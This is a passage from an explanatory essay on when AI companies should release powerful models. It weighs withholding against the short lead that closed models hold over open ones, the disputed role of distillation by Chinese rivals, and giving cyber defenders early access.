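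Limiting who can use a model may also send people to models with fewer safeguards. A customer who can't get an American model may use a Chinese one that anyone can download and modify. If its makers trained it on Claude's answers, the customer gets some of Claude's ability without Anthropic's filters.

### A lead that expires

Holding a model back probably won't keep its abilities scarce for years, which makes all these drawbacks harder to accept. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the latest models' abilities are in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. If so, competitors following the same trends can expect to reach the same level before long.

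A company that withholds a model for two months therefore gives up about half the time in which it has something customers can't download for free. The threshold rule leads to the same advice. Suppose each period is a month, the roll of an ordinary die sets the stakes, and a month of general release lowers the chance of keeping the lead by 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.99, a company whose lead would otherwise last about four years on average (a persistence of 0.98) should wait for a roll of 4 or more before releasing the model. If the lead would last four months (0.75), the company should release on a 2 or more, because the lead will probably be gone before a better occasion comes. The rule fits only roughly, because it assumes that the holder of a secret can stop using it the next month, and a company can't easily withdraw an AI model that customers have built into their work.

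However, the lead may partly depend on who has access to the model. The American agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the Chinese companies develop AI. If they are right, rivals can't start copying until the company releases the model, and keeping it back would lengthen the lead. The Chinese government attributes its companies' progress to their own work. If that is right, competitors will catch up almost as fast without access to the model. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has published a measurement of how much each contributes. A company that has caught up by distillation could still take the lead by improving its model in other ways. This is compatible with the claim by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, that the Chinese "can never get ahead of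 us" by distilling.

Epoch's figure is also an average over many abilities, so the gap in any one of them may be wider. Zhipu made an effort to collect answers about hacking shortly before it released GLM 5.3, which suggests it thought it was behind in that area.

A short lead weakens the case for withholding a model until a better time, but not the case for letting defenders use it first. A four-month lead is long enough to find and repair many serious flaws, though many computer owners will not have installed the patches by then. The company has to give defenders access quickly, because if vetting a hospital takes three months, the hospital has only one month to use the model before attackers can download something similar.
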